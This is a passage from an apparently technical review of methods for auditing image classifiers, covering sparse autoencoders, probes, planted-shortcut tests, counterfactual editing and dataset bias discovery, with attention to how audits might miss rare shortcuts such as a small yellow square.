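Zhang and colleagues point out that the atom that best matches a concept need not be best described by that concept. In their example, an atom that fires on every tiger also fires on cars. A search for "tiger" would find this atom, but an auditor who then attributed its effect on the classifier to tigers might be wrong.

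### Probes, random dictionaries and unknown concepts

Anyone who has labels could train a probe instead of using a dictionary. In Klotz and colleagues' tests on birds with CLIP, probes did much better than every type of SAE, so the vectors contained information that small groups of atoms didn't expose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language-model activations under four difficult conditions that should have favoured SAEs. These included very few examples and very unbalanced classes, which also occur with rare concepts. Probes that used SAE atoms did better than simpler methods on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

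*Position* gives a good answer to the comparison with probes by arguing that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, where a probe isn't an option.

It doesn't answer an objection in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, however. The paper replaced part of the SAE, either the atoms' directions or their patterns of activity, with random values. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A random dictionary doesn't need labels either, so if it were as good as a trained one, the case for using trained SAEs to discover concepts would fail too.

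The scores themselves may be at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of a standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, found that two of the tests shouldn't be used, including one meant to measure the removal of spurious correlations. Probing with a few atoms was the most reliable test, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same type of SAE. If the tests are this imprecise, near-equal scores could hide real differences, and the Matryoshka SAE's small lead over the ReLU SAE on ADE20K shouldn't count for much.

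Results on images give better reason to think that training matters. Untrained SAEs scored nearly zero when Klotz and colleagues edited single attributes, and on ADE20K the trained SAEs found over five times as many classes as principal components did. Both comparisons are less strict than the one in *Sanity Checks*, which kept part of the SAE random and trained the rest. Running those partly random baselines on the edited bird pictures would be a much better test and would take few resources.

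The evidence is weaker for discovery itself, because researchers used labels to pick the best atoms in all of these tests, as Choi and colleagues did when they compared ConSDL with SAEs on real images. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* offers only an anecdote about browsing without labels. The researchers consistently found the earlier atoms of their Matryoshka SAEs more interesting than the later ones. The earlier atoms are also the most general, so an auditor who started with them would probably reach the yellow square last.

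## Tests on classifiers with planted shortcuts

In a planted-shortcut test, researchers deliberately train a classifier on images in which some property, such as the background, predicts the label far better than it should. They then check whether the audit identifies that property and whether removing it changes the predictions. This design can test discovery, unlike matching atoms to labelled concepts, because the researchers know the shortcut and can hide it from whoever reviews the atoms.

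The usual score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Each group is one combination of label and shortcut. A classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds only by the background gets every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Muhamed and colleagues use this score in their test on biographies.

### Common shortcuts, rare counterexamples

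Nearly all planted shortcuts are common in the training images. A typical design makes the shortcut agree with the label in 98% or 100% of them. With two equally common classes, a background that marks one class appears in about half of the images, 5,000 times the share of the yellow square. Only the counterexamples, where the shortcut and the label disagree, are rare. By the $p\,a^2$ rule, an atom for that background reduces error 5,000 times as much as an equally strong atom for the square, so almost any dictionary will have one. A successful test is therefore evidence that an auditor can use an existing atom to find a shortcut, but hardly any evidence that the dictionary would have an atom for a rare marking.

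Researchers plant strong shortcuts because the test needs a classifier that clearly relies on the shortcut. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats trained on ordinary photographs was already 99.6% to 100% accurate, so they deliberately strengthened its shortcut. A rare shortcut is also harder to score because worst-group accuracy depends only on predicted labels, and five marked airplanes may change only the predicted probabilities.

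Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, at least vary how closely the shortcut follows the label. They drew a green dot on training photographs of skin lesions, mostly melanomas, and then tested the classifiers on images with the dot moved to other lesions:

| | Strong shortcut | Weak shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas with the dot | 90% | 80% |
| Other lesions with the dot | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy lost when the dot moves | 25.1 points | 11.5 points |
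| Accuracy regained by removing the dot's axis | 19.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Average cost of removing the best other axis | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

Removal repaired about 80% of the damage from the strong shortcut but only 45% from the weak one, even though the weak dot is more common. Melanomas make up about 11% of this dataset, so the dot is on roughly 14% of the images in the strong setting and 18% in the weak one. The two settings differ in how reliably the dot predicts melanoma, and in both the dot is more than a thousand times as common as the yellow square.

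DDxBasis also differs from a sparse dictionary in ways that matter here. Sparse dictionaries don't use the class labels, whereas DDxBasis builds the explanation into the classifier itself. It learns 144 concepts whose evidence adds up to the score for each class, then sorts them into a few two-ended axes, six for skin lesions, so that

$$s_c = \sum_{j=1}^{6} s_{jc} + b_c$$

holds exactly, where $s_{jc}$ is the evidence from axis $j$ for class $c$. Nothing that affects the score can hide in a reconstruction error, and an auditor has only six axes to read. The sorting also gathered up the dot, which had been spread over 12 of the 144 concepts.

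But training keeps each axis's average share of the decisions above a minimum, so a marking that matters in 1 of 10,000 images could hardly get its own axis. Naming the axis was also easier than it looks, because the medical vision-language model that labeled one end "a green dot" selected from a fixed list of terms, which must have included green dots.

In a different experiment, Huang and colleagues tested much rarer concepts, although these aren't shortcuts. They merged rare types of bone-marrow cell into more common classes before training. One of these types supplied only 47 of 171,374 images, or about 1 in 3,600, yet a single axis ranked its cells above those of its common relative 92% of the time. That is impressive for so rare a type, but about 8% of the 11,994 common cells, or nearly a thousand, would still rank above a typical rare one. An auditor starting with the highest-ranked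 images might therefore never notice the rare type.

### When labels choose the atoms

*Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* selects an atom for suppression if its average activation on images with the unwanted attribute exceeds its average on the other images by a threshold $\tau$. This requires attribute labels for every image, so the experiment tests the removal of known shortcuts but not the discovery of unknown ones. The shortcuts are associations CLIP had already learned, not ones planted in its training.

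On CelebA, suppressing the atoms for blond hair raised worst-group accuracy at classifying gender from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layer. The reported scores move in steps of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 pictures and that six more were classified correctly. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, suppression in the best layer raised the score from 22.4% to 24.6%, and suppression at seven of the 12 layers left it unchanged. When the researchers accepted a drop of up to 4% in the other groups, the scores rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

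Suppression worked much better against words written on pictures. Writing "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP label it a tiger. The researchers compared photographs with and without added text to choose 495 of 49,152 atoms, then suppressed them all. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one set of pictures with writing on them, but by only four to six points on two others. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. A plain yellow square varies far less than written words, so suppressing it would presumably take fewer than 495 atoms.

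Two of the three main tests by Bender and colleagues also rely on labels. In Square, an artificial task, the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness matches the square's in 98% of the training images. In CelebA-Blond, the classifier judges hair colour and the shortcut is sex, again with a 98% match. For both tests, Bender and colleagues fitted a few directions to labels for the properties in question instead of using an SAE. The CelebA-Blond dictionary had only two directions, "blond hair" and "male".

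Their method, DiDAE, edits an activation and turns the result back into a picture. It moves activation $x$ along direction $d_j$,

$$x' = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j,$$

where $z_j'$ is the highest or lowest weight that the direction has on a set of validation images. An image generator then draws the picture that $x'$ describes. Such a picture is a *counterfactual*, since it depicts what the image would have looked like with one property changed. If the classifier changes its label although the property it should judge is still the same, the picture exposes a shortcut. It then joins the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains a little longer.

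Bender and colleagues report the repair as a *Gain*, the share of the remaining error that it removes:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy averaged over the groups. The average Gain was 77% on Square and 36% on CelebA-Blond. SCE, a method that searches for each counterfactual by gradient descent, did better on Square, at 91%, but took about 2,400 times as long per picture.

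The third test did use an SAE, with 1,024 atoms and $k = 16$, on tissue slides. The task was to detect tumours, and the hospital that supplied the slide predicted the label in every training image. DiDAE edited the two atoms with the largest weight in a linear approximation to the classifier, so choosing them required no hospital labels. The Gain averaged 35%, though it varied a lot between the four runs. An unpoisoned classifier, which an auditor wouldn't normally have, served as the reviewer and determined which pictures still showed the same tissue type.

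Bender and colleagues also tried projecting the unwanted direction out of the activations and retraining the last layer. This was much less effective than training on edited pictures, with a Gain of 53% versus 85% on Square and 23% versus 71% on CelebA-Blond. They think the network spreads each concept over several redundant directions, which is also why suppressing a single atom can make a shortcut look harmless.

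### Ranking atoms by flipped predictions

DiDAE can also search a dictionary without knowing the shortcut:

1. Approximate the classifier's score by a weighted sum over the atoms, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The atoms that remain are the candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, check whether moving the atom to the end of its range would flip the approximate score.
3. Draw the pictures for those edits and run the real classifier on them.
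4. Count a flip only if the label changes and the atom really moved in the intended direction in the new picture.

The audit ranks atoms by their number of verified flips. In the fireboat test, the planted shortcut was a jet of water, and its atom ranked first of 6,144. Of its 444 predicted flips, 109 occurred when the real classifier was run on the pictures, and 92 passed the last check. Checking the pictures improves the ranking. For example, an atom that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only four were verified.

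However, Bender and colleagues used the dictionary itself to plant the water-jet shortcut. They kept a fireboat image for training only if the same atom was active on it, and a lifeboat image only if it wasn't. The dictionary was therefore certain to have an atom for the shortcut, and they say that finding it checks the ranking and isn't a discovery. The test measures the second factor in the formula for the chance that an audit finds a concept, and sets the first to 1.

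Their synthetic set of 1,000 concepts comes closer to testing recovery. Each concept is a three-digit number, each of the 12,500 images shows about four numbers, and each number appears in 50 images, or 0.4%. An SAE with 1,000 atoms separated the numbers well enough that switching off an atom erased its number from the picture and left the others intact. This result is encouraging because 0.4% is rarer than most concepts in the tests on real photographs, but the conditions were very favourable. Bender and colleagues had trained the network to report which numbers were present, the dictionary had enough atoms for all of them, and each number had ten times as many examples as the yellow square. They also kept only the examples in which exactly the chosen atom had switched off.

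In a two-class version, number 128 decides the class and number 713 is the shortcut. The ranking put the atoms for these two numbers first and gave every other atom a score of zero. Repair then raised average group accuracy from 74% to 87%. But if the two classes were reasonably balanced, number 128 appeared in far more than 0.4% of the images, so the shortcut was probably no longer rare either.

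A rare shortcut could easily drop out at the first step. Suppose an atom is active at strength 1 in a share $p$ of images, adds $e$ to the score when active, and is independent of the other atoms. With penalty $\lambda$, its weight stays above zero only if

$$2p(1-p)\,e > \lambda.$$

For $e = 3$, an atom active in half of the images survives any penalty below 1.5, but the atom for the yellow square survives only penalties below 0.0006. A penalty strong enough to shorten the list would probably remove the yellow square's atom.

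Rarity matters less in the later steps. An edit can add an atom to any picture, so the number of flips doesn't depend on how often the concept occurs naturally. But the method takes the top of the atom's range from the validation images, so if none of them contains a yellow square, the edit would add almost nothing. The image generator would also have to draw a marking that hardly ever appeared in its training images. An auditor could partly avoid both problems by pasting squares into some of the validation images, but only if the auditor already suspected that the classifier relied on squares.

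### Chest drains and AI reviewers

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the reviewer in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The classifier's task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, the drain perfectly predicted the disease, since 576 showed both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 showed neither.

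The classifier was a single linear layer on top of a frozen X-ray network. Fel and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms and $k = 64$ on the network's output, and kept the 120 atoms whose peak activation best separated the two classes. For each atom, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a row of the five training X-rays on which the atom fired most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and had to describe the structure and score it from 0 to 10. It didn't see how often the atom fired, which class it favoured or which patients had drains. The review covered 1% of the dictionary and 600 image views.

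Fel and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked whether each atom marked a tube. The model flagged 24 atoms. In the second, they asked only for cues that aren't evidence of pneumothorax, giving medical equipment as an example but not mentioning drains. The model flagged 38 atoms, including 18 of the 24. Besides tubes, these atoms marked heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip along the border. These additional cues are the most interesting result for an auditor because nobody had planted them.

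The flagged atoms then guided a repair. Fel and colleagues used them to guess which X-rays showed a drain, and compared the two sets of guesses to find up to eight directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ along which the activations differed. In the simplest version, they retrained the linear layer with an extra penalty,

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{r} (w \cdot v_i)^2,$$

which discourages the weights $w$ from using those directions. For both sets of instructions, the eight directions captured 98% of the length of the drain direction computed from real labels. Eight random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would capture about 10%, so the model had evidently flagged the right atoms.

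Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Several versions of the repair matched or exceeded 56.0%. The scores above 56.0% are weak evidence that the repair outperforms balanced training, because each group in the test set had only 25 patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 56.0% (14 correct out of 25) is about 35% to 76%. The rise from 33.3% is more convincing because it occurred with several different penalties.

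The repair's improvement in accuracy also depended on drain labels, although the atoms came from an audit that didn't use them. Fel and colleagues derived the guesses about drains from 600 X-rays they had balanced by disease and drain, which requires labels. In the original training data, every pneumothorax case has a drain, so no comparison within that class could have isolated the drain. They also chose the number of directions and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which again requires labels.

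For a rare shortcut, the main obstacle would be selecting the 120 atoms. Fel and colleagues ranked atoms by how far their AUROC is from 0.5, where the AUROC is the chance that the atom scores a random image of one class above a random image of the other. An atom that fires on a share $q$ of one class and never on the other has an AUROC of $0.5 + q/2$. A clean drain atom would score 1. The atom for the yellow square, active on 5 of 5,000 airplanes, would score 0.5005 and rank below every atom that happens to be slightly more active on airplanes, so no human or AI reviewer would ever see it.

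### Controls with a known answer, and with none

An audit that reported a shortcut in every classifier would pass all of these tests. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem more carefully than the studies above. Their audit uses an image generator with a slider for each of seven features on a dermatology checklist, and measures how much a classifier's melanoma score changes as a slider moves from 0 to 1. They compared it with TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to the direction that separates images with a concept from random images. Neither method uses a sparse dictionary, but the same controls would suit an audit that does.

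A *positive control* is a classifier trained to detect a known feature, which a sound audit should then identify. Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect one chosen feature instead of melanoma. Their control for blue-whitish veil, a hazy colour over part of a lesion, failed in all four test conditions. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of at least 0.5. The control compared the top and bottom quarters of images by veil score, so almost none of the "high" images showed a clear veil. The two groups differed far more in blood vessels than in veil. The audit reported that the classifier responded strongly to blood vessels, which may well be what the classifier had learned.

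Rahman and colleagues then matched the images so that each pair differed in one feature and very little in the other six. The audit then identified the right feature for all 16 controls, and TCAV did so for 11. But the 16 controls covered only four features, and veil wasn't among them because its slider didn't work well enough. Matching also requires many examples. In a second round with a different labelling model, one feature went untested because it had only 37 training pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50. The yellow square would supply only five pairs, so an auditor would have to paste squares into other images to build a control.

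The *negative controls* were 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels. Shuffling breaks any real connection between a feature and the label, yet the audit still found statistically significant effects in these classifiers, and in some cases it ranked features in a way that would have counted as a success for a positive control. A network trained on shuffled labels still changes its output in some way when an image is darker, and with enough images any consistent change becomes statistically significant, however small.

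The size of an effect is a better guide, but only relative to how much the classifier's scores vary. The first shuffled classifier seemed to pass easily because its scores barely varied, and its largest effect was only 2.3% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. When Rahman and colleagues divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its scores, that figure rose to 47%. On a comparable scale, the pigmentation slider moved the real classifiers' scores about four times as much as those of the shuffled ones. It also raised the melanoma score in all 21 real classifiers they tested, so the pigmentation finding holds up well.

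An auditor using an SAE could do the same by suppressing each atom in the real classifier and in several shuffled ones. This takes little compute if only the last layer is trainable, because the activations and the dictionary stay the same. However, with 18 shuffled classifiers, an atom with no special role has a 1 in 19 chance of having its largest effect in the real one, so about 26 of 500 such atoms would stand out by chance. Comparing each atom's effect with the largest effect among all 500 atoms in each shuffled classifier avoids this.

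Shuffling works less well for very rare concepts. With ten equally common classes, about 9% of shuffles give at least three of the five images with yellow squares the same label. In the most favourable of Yang and colleagues' experiments, three marked images were enough to create a shortcut. One or two of 18 shuffled classifiers might therefore learn a small but real yellow-square shortcut, and the auditor would wrongly treat its effect as noise. The auditor could prevent this by giving the five marked images five different labels in every shuffle, but only for a marking they have already found.

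## Audits of existing classifiers and image datasets

Someone auditing a classifier that is already in use has no known right answers to check the results against. Researchers who study real datasets usually start with known biases or tissue patterns so that they can score their method. They then apply it where nobody knows what it should find, and they have to check each new finding separately.

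### Necklaces on mannequins

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) looked for concepts that appear unusually often with particular classes in image datasets. They trained a ReLU SAE with 32,768 atoms on CLIP's patch activations for ImageNet, filtered these to 3,103 atoms, and had GPT-4o name each one from its five top images, which cost about seven dollars in total.

The names are only for human readers, and the next step doesn't use them. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be CLIP's similarity between image $x$ and the name of class $y$. Atom $j$ gets the score

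$$A_j = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } j)} + \frac{P(y \mid \text{only } j)}{P(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where each ratio is an average over 128 training images of the class. The first ratio compares the picture with a copy in which the region where the atom fires is blank. The second uses a copy that shows nothing but that region. ConceptScope then sorts the atoms for each class:

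- *Target* concepts have a score above a threshold for the class. For a sea turtle, these include the shell.
- *Context* concepts are all the others, such as a beach or the sea.
- *Bias* concepts are context concepts whose average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for its context concepts.

About three quarters of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater, so the beach is a bias concept.

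CLIP supplies both the atoms and the scores, so its associations could distort the sorting. To check this, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched the name "albatross" slightly better to the ocean pictures than to the forest ones (0.281 against 0.252). But the ocean's score $A_j$ stayed between 0.83 and 0.88, well below the 1.05 to 1.15 for "seabird", so the method correctly sorted the ocean as context. A test on one kind of bird is weak evidence, although three versions of CLIP trained on different data also agreed closely on the sorting.

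On datasets with known biases, Choi and Lim took the bias concepts of one class and retrieved the ten test images of another class that activated them most. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all ten images showed the expected background or attribute. The same was true for two older methods that start from a classifier's mistakes. On NICO++, 73–74% of the retrieved images showed it, compared with 60–67% for the better of the older methods. These biases, like most planted shortcuts, dominate the classes in which they occur, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method finds rare concepts.

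Choi and Lim's new findings in ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes, include necklaces that often appear on mannequins, bridegrooms that appear with East Asian cultural settings, and ice rinks that appear with New York City. They found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across the datasets they searched. These findings are about the data, so anyone can confirm them by looking through the photographs, but they don't show whether a classifier uses mannequins to recognise necklaces.

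They came closest to testing that in an experiment with 34 existing ImageNet classifiers. They split each class's test images by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than their averages in the class's training images. Accuracy was highest where both concepts were strong, lower where only the target was strong, lower still where only the bias was strong, and lowest where both were weak. The order was the same for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

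We would expect this pattern if classifiers rely partly on an object's usual surroundings, but it would also appear if unusual photographs were harder to classify for other reasons, for example because the object is small or partly hidden. The comparison also pools all the classes, so it can't confirm the mannequin finding in particular. Editing the mannequins out of necklace photographs and rerunning the classifiers would be a much better test.

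### What the filters remove

Before sorting anything, ConceptScope discards about 90% of its atoms. It computes an atom's activation on an image as the average over all 257 of CLIP's tokens (256 patches and the class token), then applies two filters:

1. Drop the atom if its activation never exceeds 0.5 on any ImageNet training image.
2. Drop the atom if its average activation over all the training images exceeds 0.1.

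The second filter is harmless for rare concepts. An atom that is active on 1 of 10,000 images would need an average activation above 1,000 on those images to exceed the filter's limit of 0.1. But the filter could remove a common shortcut. If a background appears in a fifth of the images and its atom has an average activation of 0.6 on them, the overall average is 0.12, so the atom would be removed before the audit begins.

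The first filter depends only on an atom's best image, so an atom that is active on a single image can pass. Atoms for small markings are much more likely to fail, because the filter averages activation over patches. If the atom for the yellow square is active in only one patch, its activation there has to reach about 129 to bring the average above 0.5. An atom for a background that fills half the picture needs only about 1 per patch.

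Rarity also matters indirectly, because a rare concept has fewer chances to activate its atom very strongly. If an atom's strength varies between images according to an exponential distribution, its expected maximum is 2.3 times the mean across five images, but 9.1 times the mean across 5,000. The filter could therefore easily keep a common concept and drop a rare one with the same typical strength.

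So the first filter could remove a weakly expressed rare concept, but this is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Choi and Lim chose 0.5 because they observed that activations above it consistently showed clear concepts and lower ones did not. This observation suggests that most atoms below the cutoff are unclear, but it isn't a test with known rare concepts. The inference could also be too pessimistic, because information travels between patches in CLIP, so an atom for the square might fire weakly across much of the picture, which would raise its average.

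Even if the atom passed the first filter, it would probably drop out later, because Choi and Lim compute the score $A_j$ only for the 20 atoms with the highest average activation in each class. The square's atom would rank very low, since it is active on only five of 5,000 airplanes. An auditor looking for rare concepts could keep the dictionary but use the maximum over patches, recalibrate the first filter, and replace the top-20 rule with one that ignores frequency.

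### Describing a tissue classifier in words

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid et al., 2026) audits classifiers for microscope slides of tissue. A whole slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the classifier cuts it into tiles, about 12,000 for an average slide. It computes an embedding for each tile, averages the embeddings using learned attention weights, and applies a linear layer to the result.

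The audit uses a fixed dictionary of 989 pathology terms, such as "signet ring cell", instead of learning atoms. Lazard and colleagues took the terms from the captions of teaching videos and used a text encoder to turn each into a direction $c_j$. Sparse coding then describes the averaged embedding with about 25 terms. Because the last layer is linear, its output splits exactly into

$$\ell = \sum_j u_j\,(c_j \cdot w) + e + b,$$

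where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the class, $u_j$ is the weight of term $j$, $w$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and constant, and $e$ is whatever the terms fail to describe. A language model turns the average contributions across the slides into one to three sentences.

To score the method, Lazard and colleagues used 11 classes, mostly types of cancer, whose appearance is well known. They compiled a short reference description of each from the literature, and a pathologist reviewed it. A language model then compared the generated text with the reference, claim by claim:

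| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Similarity of each tile to every term | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms for each tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse code for each tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse code for the whole slide | 0.50 |

The random baseline is the most useful part of this comparison. An F1 of 0.11 isn't significantly better than random terms, though without the baseline it might pass for a modest success. For basal-like breast cancer, random terms scored 0.23 and the similarity method 0.20, so even a fairly plausible description can be worthless as evidence. The two sparse methods clearly beat the baseline. Coding the whole slide at once took 5.5 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 66.5 seconds for coding all the tiles.

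A pathologist graded 47 of the explanations to check the automated judge, and the two sets of scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87). The most common error the pathologist found was describing a feature that wouldn't be expected in the organ. Some of these errors seem to come from the encoder, which gives nearly identical embeddings to "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", a kind of abnormal skin cell. Other descriptions were more specific than the reference, which can lower their scores even if they are correct.

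Lazard and colleagues knew the correct terms, so they could also measure the effect of gaps in the dictionary. Adding the missing reference terms raised average recall by eight percentage points, and recall for one type of liver cancer by 33. Adding thousands of other terms from the same captions gave no significant improvement, so the dictionary's size was a smaller problem than its reliance on those captions.

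The choice of terms is a more serious limitation for shortcuts and rare markings. One filter kept only about the most common tenth of the candidate phrases, and another discarded phrases that don't describe tissue. So an ink mark on the glass would probably have no term, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. Its effect would end up in $e$, though some of it might be attributed to unrelated terms. An auditor could look for slides with an unusually large $e$, but $e$ also includes a correction for differences between image and text embeddings.

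Averaging is another obstacle, because the language model is given only terms whose average contribution exceeds 0.0001. A term that matters on 1 of 10,000 slides would have to change the log-odds by more than 1 on that slide to be included, and would still rank near the bottom of the list.

The part of the evaluation without known answers covers 26 molecular traits. For most of them, pathologists don't know what visible features to expect. The method produced 34 descriptions. For head and neck cancers caused by HPV, it described dark-staining "basaloid" cells and a dense infiltrate of lymphocytes, which broadly agrees with two earlier studies. It also added details that neither study establishes. Lazard and colleagues present all 34 descriptions as hypotheses for experts to validate, which seems right because the method had an F1 of 0.50 on easier cases.

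Repeating the audit on slides from another source partly checks its results without requiring a known answer. For lung cancer, the descriptions were about as accurate on a second collection as on the first. For basal-like breast cancer, the F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.31, and for one type of colorectal cancer, it fell from 0.43 to 0.27. The second collection had far fewer slides for these two cancers, so some of the expected features may not have been present.

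### Ranking images by risk

An auditor who has time to view only some of the images can also rank the images directly. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) do this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, using heat maps of the regions that influence a classifier. Their audit measures how much work a ranking saves the auditor. It doesn't test the method on unknown shortcuts, because they created strong correlations in the training data and the method needs labels for the attribute in question.

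They compared the classifier's heat maps with those of two other networks, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute, such as a patient's sex. A "shortcut map" shows the regions that the classifier shares with the attribute network, after allowing for the balanced one, and a "task map" shows the regions it shares with the balanced network, after allowing for the attribute one. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, on the maps rather than on activations, to summarise the pairs of maps as eight recurring patterns, or *shortcut groups*.

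Each image gets the risk score

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \pi_k(x)\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $\pi_k(x)$ is the share of pattern $k$ in the image's maps and $\epsilon_k$ is the error rate associated with that pattern. Achara and colleagues estimated the patterns and error rates on half of the test images and ranked the other half. The riskiest 20% contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network. A random 20% would contain 20% of them.

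The ranking worked best for a convolutional network that misclassified about 11% of the Waterbirds images. Among 500 ranked images, the top 100 would contain about 40 mistakes, compared with about 11 in a random 100. The ranking worked worst on skin lesions, where the top 100 would contain about 32 mistakes and a random 100 about 20. The top-ranked images still contained more mistakes than randomly selected ones when Achara and colleagues varied the number of images inspected.

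The eight groups aren't responsible for most of this gain. Ranking the images without groups, by how poorly the classifier's heat map matched the balanced network's, found more errors in nine of ten combinations of dataset and network. The groups are probably more useful for showing where in an image a shortcut lies. On chest X-rays, for example, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs, which is consistent with a classifier that has learned to use the patient's sex.

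Achara and colleagues checked the maps by weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the network. For a vision transformer on the X-rays, this cut the gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 to about 24 percentage points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. The smaller gap depended on which regions were weakened, since weakening randomly shuffled regions left the gap unchanged.

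Neither ranking is likely to help with the yellow square. Five images have almost no influence on eight patterns or their error rates. The simpler ranking also requires a second network trained on balanced data, and an auditor can't balance the data for a square they don't know about.

### Ranking images by rarity

*Mind the Tail* uses an SAE to choose training images. It is one of the few studies in which researchers acted on estimates of concept prevalence and measured the result. The SAE has 16,384 atoms and takes patches from DINOv3 as input. An atom's prevalence is the share of images in which it is active on at least one patch.

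In NABirds, a set of bird photographs, an atom for human hands was active on 160 of 23,929 training images, or 0.67%. The share of images that contain hands may be different, and such differences matter more for rarer concepts. Suppose the yellow square's atom fires on all five marked images in a set of 50,000 and on 0.1% of the others. Its measured prevalence would be about 55 images, 11 times the true figure.

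The method chooses a subset $S$ that makes

$$F(S) = \sum_j \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} z_{ij}\Big)$$

as large as possible, where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of atom $j$ on image $i$. If the hand atom always fires at strength 1, the first photograph with a hand adds 0.69 to the total and the eleventh adds only 0.09, so the search moves on to concepts it has neglected. Each image also gets some credit for the atoms active on similar images, which makes isolated oddities less attractive.

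The researchers then trained a classifier on a tenth of the bird photographs, chosen in four ways:

| How the images were chosen | Accuracy on all test images |
|---|---|
| Rarest atoms first | 33.1% |
| At random | 35.6% |
| Broad coverage of atoms | 37.9% |
| Broad coverage, with credit for similar images | 42.9% |

Choosing images only for their rare atoms was worse than choosing at random. It increased the presence of rare concepts by a factor of 8.2, but often picked photographs that had little in common with the rest.

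Such photographs can still be useful to an auditor, because a poor training example can reveal a shortcut. But the result suggests that a list sorted purely by rarity will be full of oddities. Requiring each listed image to have a few similar ones is a sensible remedy, and five airplanes with the same yellow square might well qualify. They would be less likely to qualify if the SAE barely encoded the square, since their nearest neighbours would then be ordinary airplanes.

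The full method kept 60 of the 160 photographs that activated the hand atom, while random selection kept 20. Accuracy on test images that strongly activated the atom rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. This is a large improvement, but it may be based on only 35 images, since the percentages are consistent with 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35. The researchers also picked out hands as an example afterwards. Accuracy on all the birds rose by 7.3 points, so not all of the gain is specific to hands.

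The Waterbirds results are the clearest evidence that part of a gain can come from something simpler. Worst-group accuracy rose from 52.3% with a random tenth of the images to 68.6% with the chosen tenth. However, 18.8% of the chosen images showed birds on the "wrong" background, compared with 4.0% of the random ones. When the researchers drew images at random but matched the chosen set's mix of birds and backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from that mix, and the rest from which images the method chose within each group.

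### Grouping mistakes directly

*Error-slice discovery* looks for groups of similar images that a classifier gets wrong, without using a dictionary. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) clusters chest X-rays by their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels. In one test, side views made up 2% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, and the classifier did badly on such views. This group made up 30% of all misclassified images. In the best cluster, it made up an average of 62% of the top ten images when the embeddings came from the images alone, and 91% when they came from the images' metadata, which record the view. This is encouraging for failures that are rare in training, but the researchers had made the group 20% of every test set, and they chose the best cluster by scoring clusters against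 the known answer. The method also depends on misclassified images, so if a classifier correctly labels all five airplanes with a yellow square, there are no errors to group. A dictionary could still contain an atom for the square.

### Finds without a count of misses

An auditor can confirm a single finding without a ground-truth list of what the audit should find. If ConceptScope links necklaces to mannequins, the auditor can count the mannequins, remove them from some photographs, add them to others, and see whether the classifier's scores change. This test can support the finding even if the rest of the audit is poor.

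Measuring recall at a given budget requires knowing how many rare concepts are actually present. Ten confirmed shortcuts could be all of them or ten out of a thousand. The average of 2.45 bias concepts per class also doesn't show how many were missed, and it depends on the cutoff of one standard deviation. A stricter cutoff would lower this average for the same photographs.

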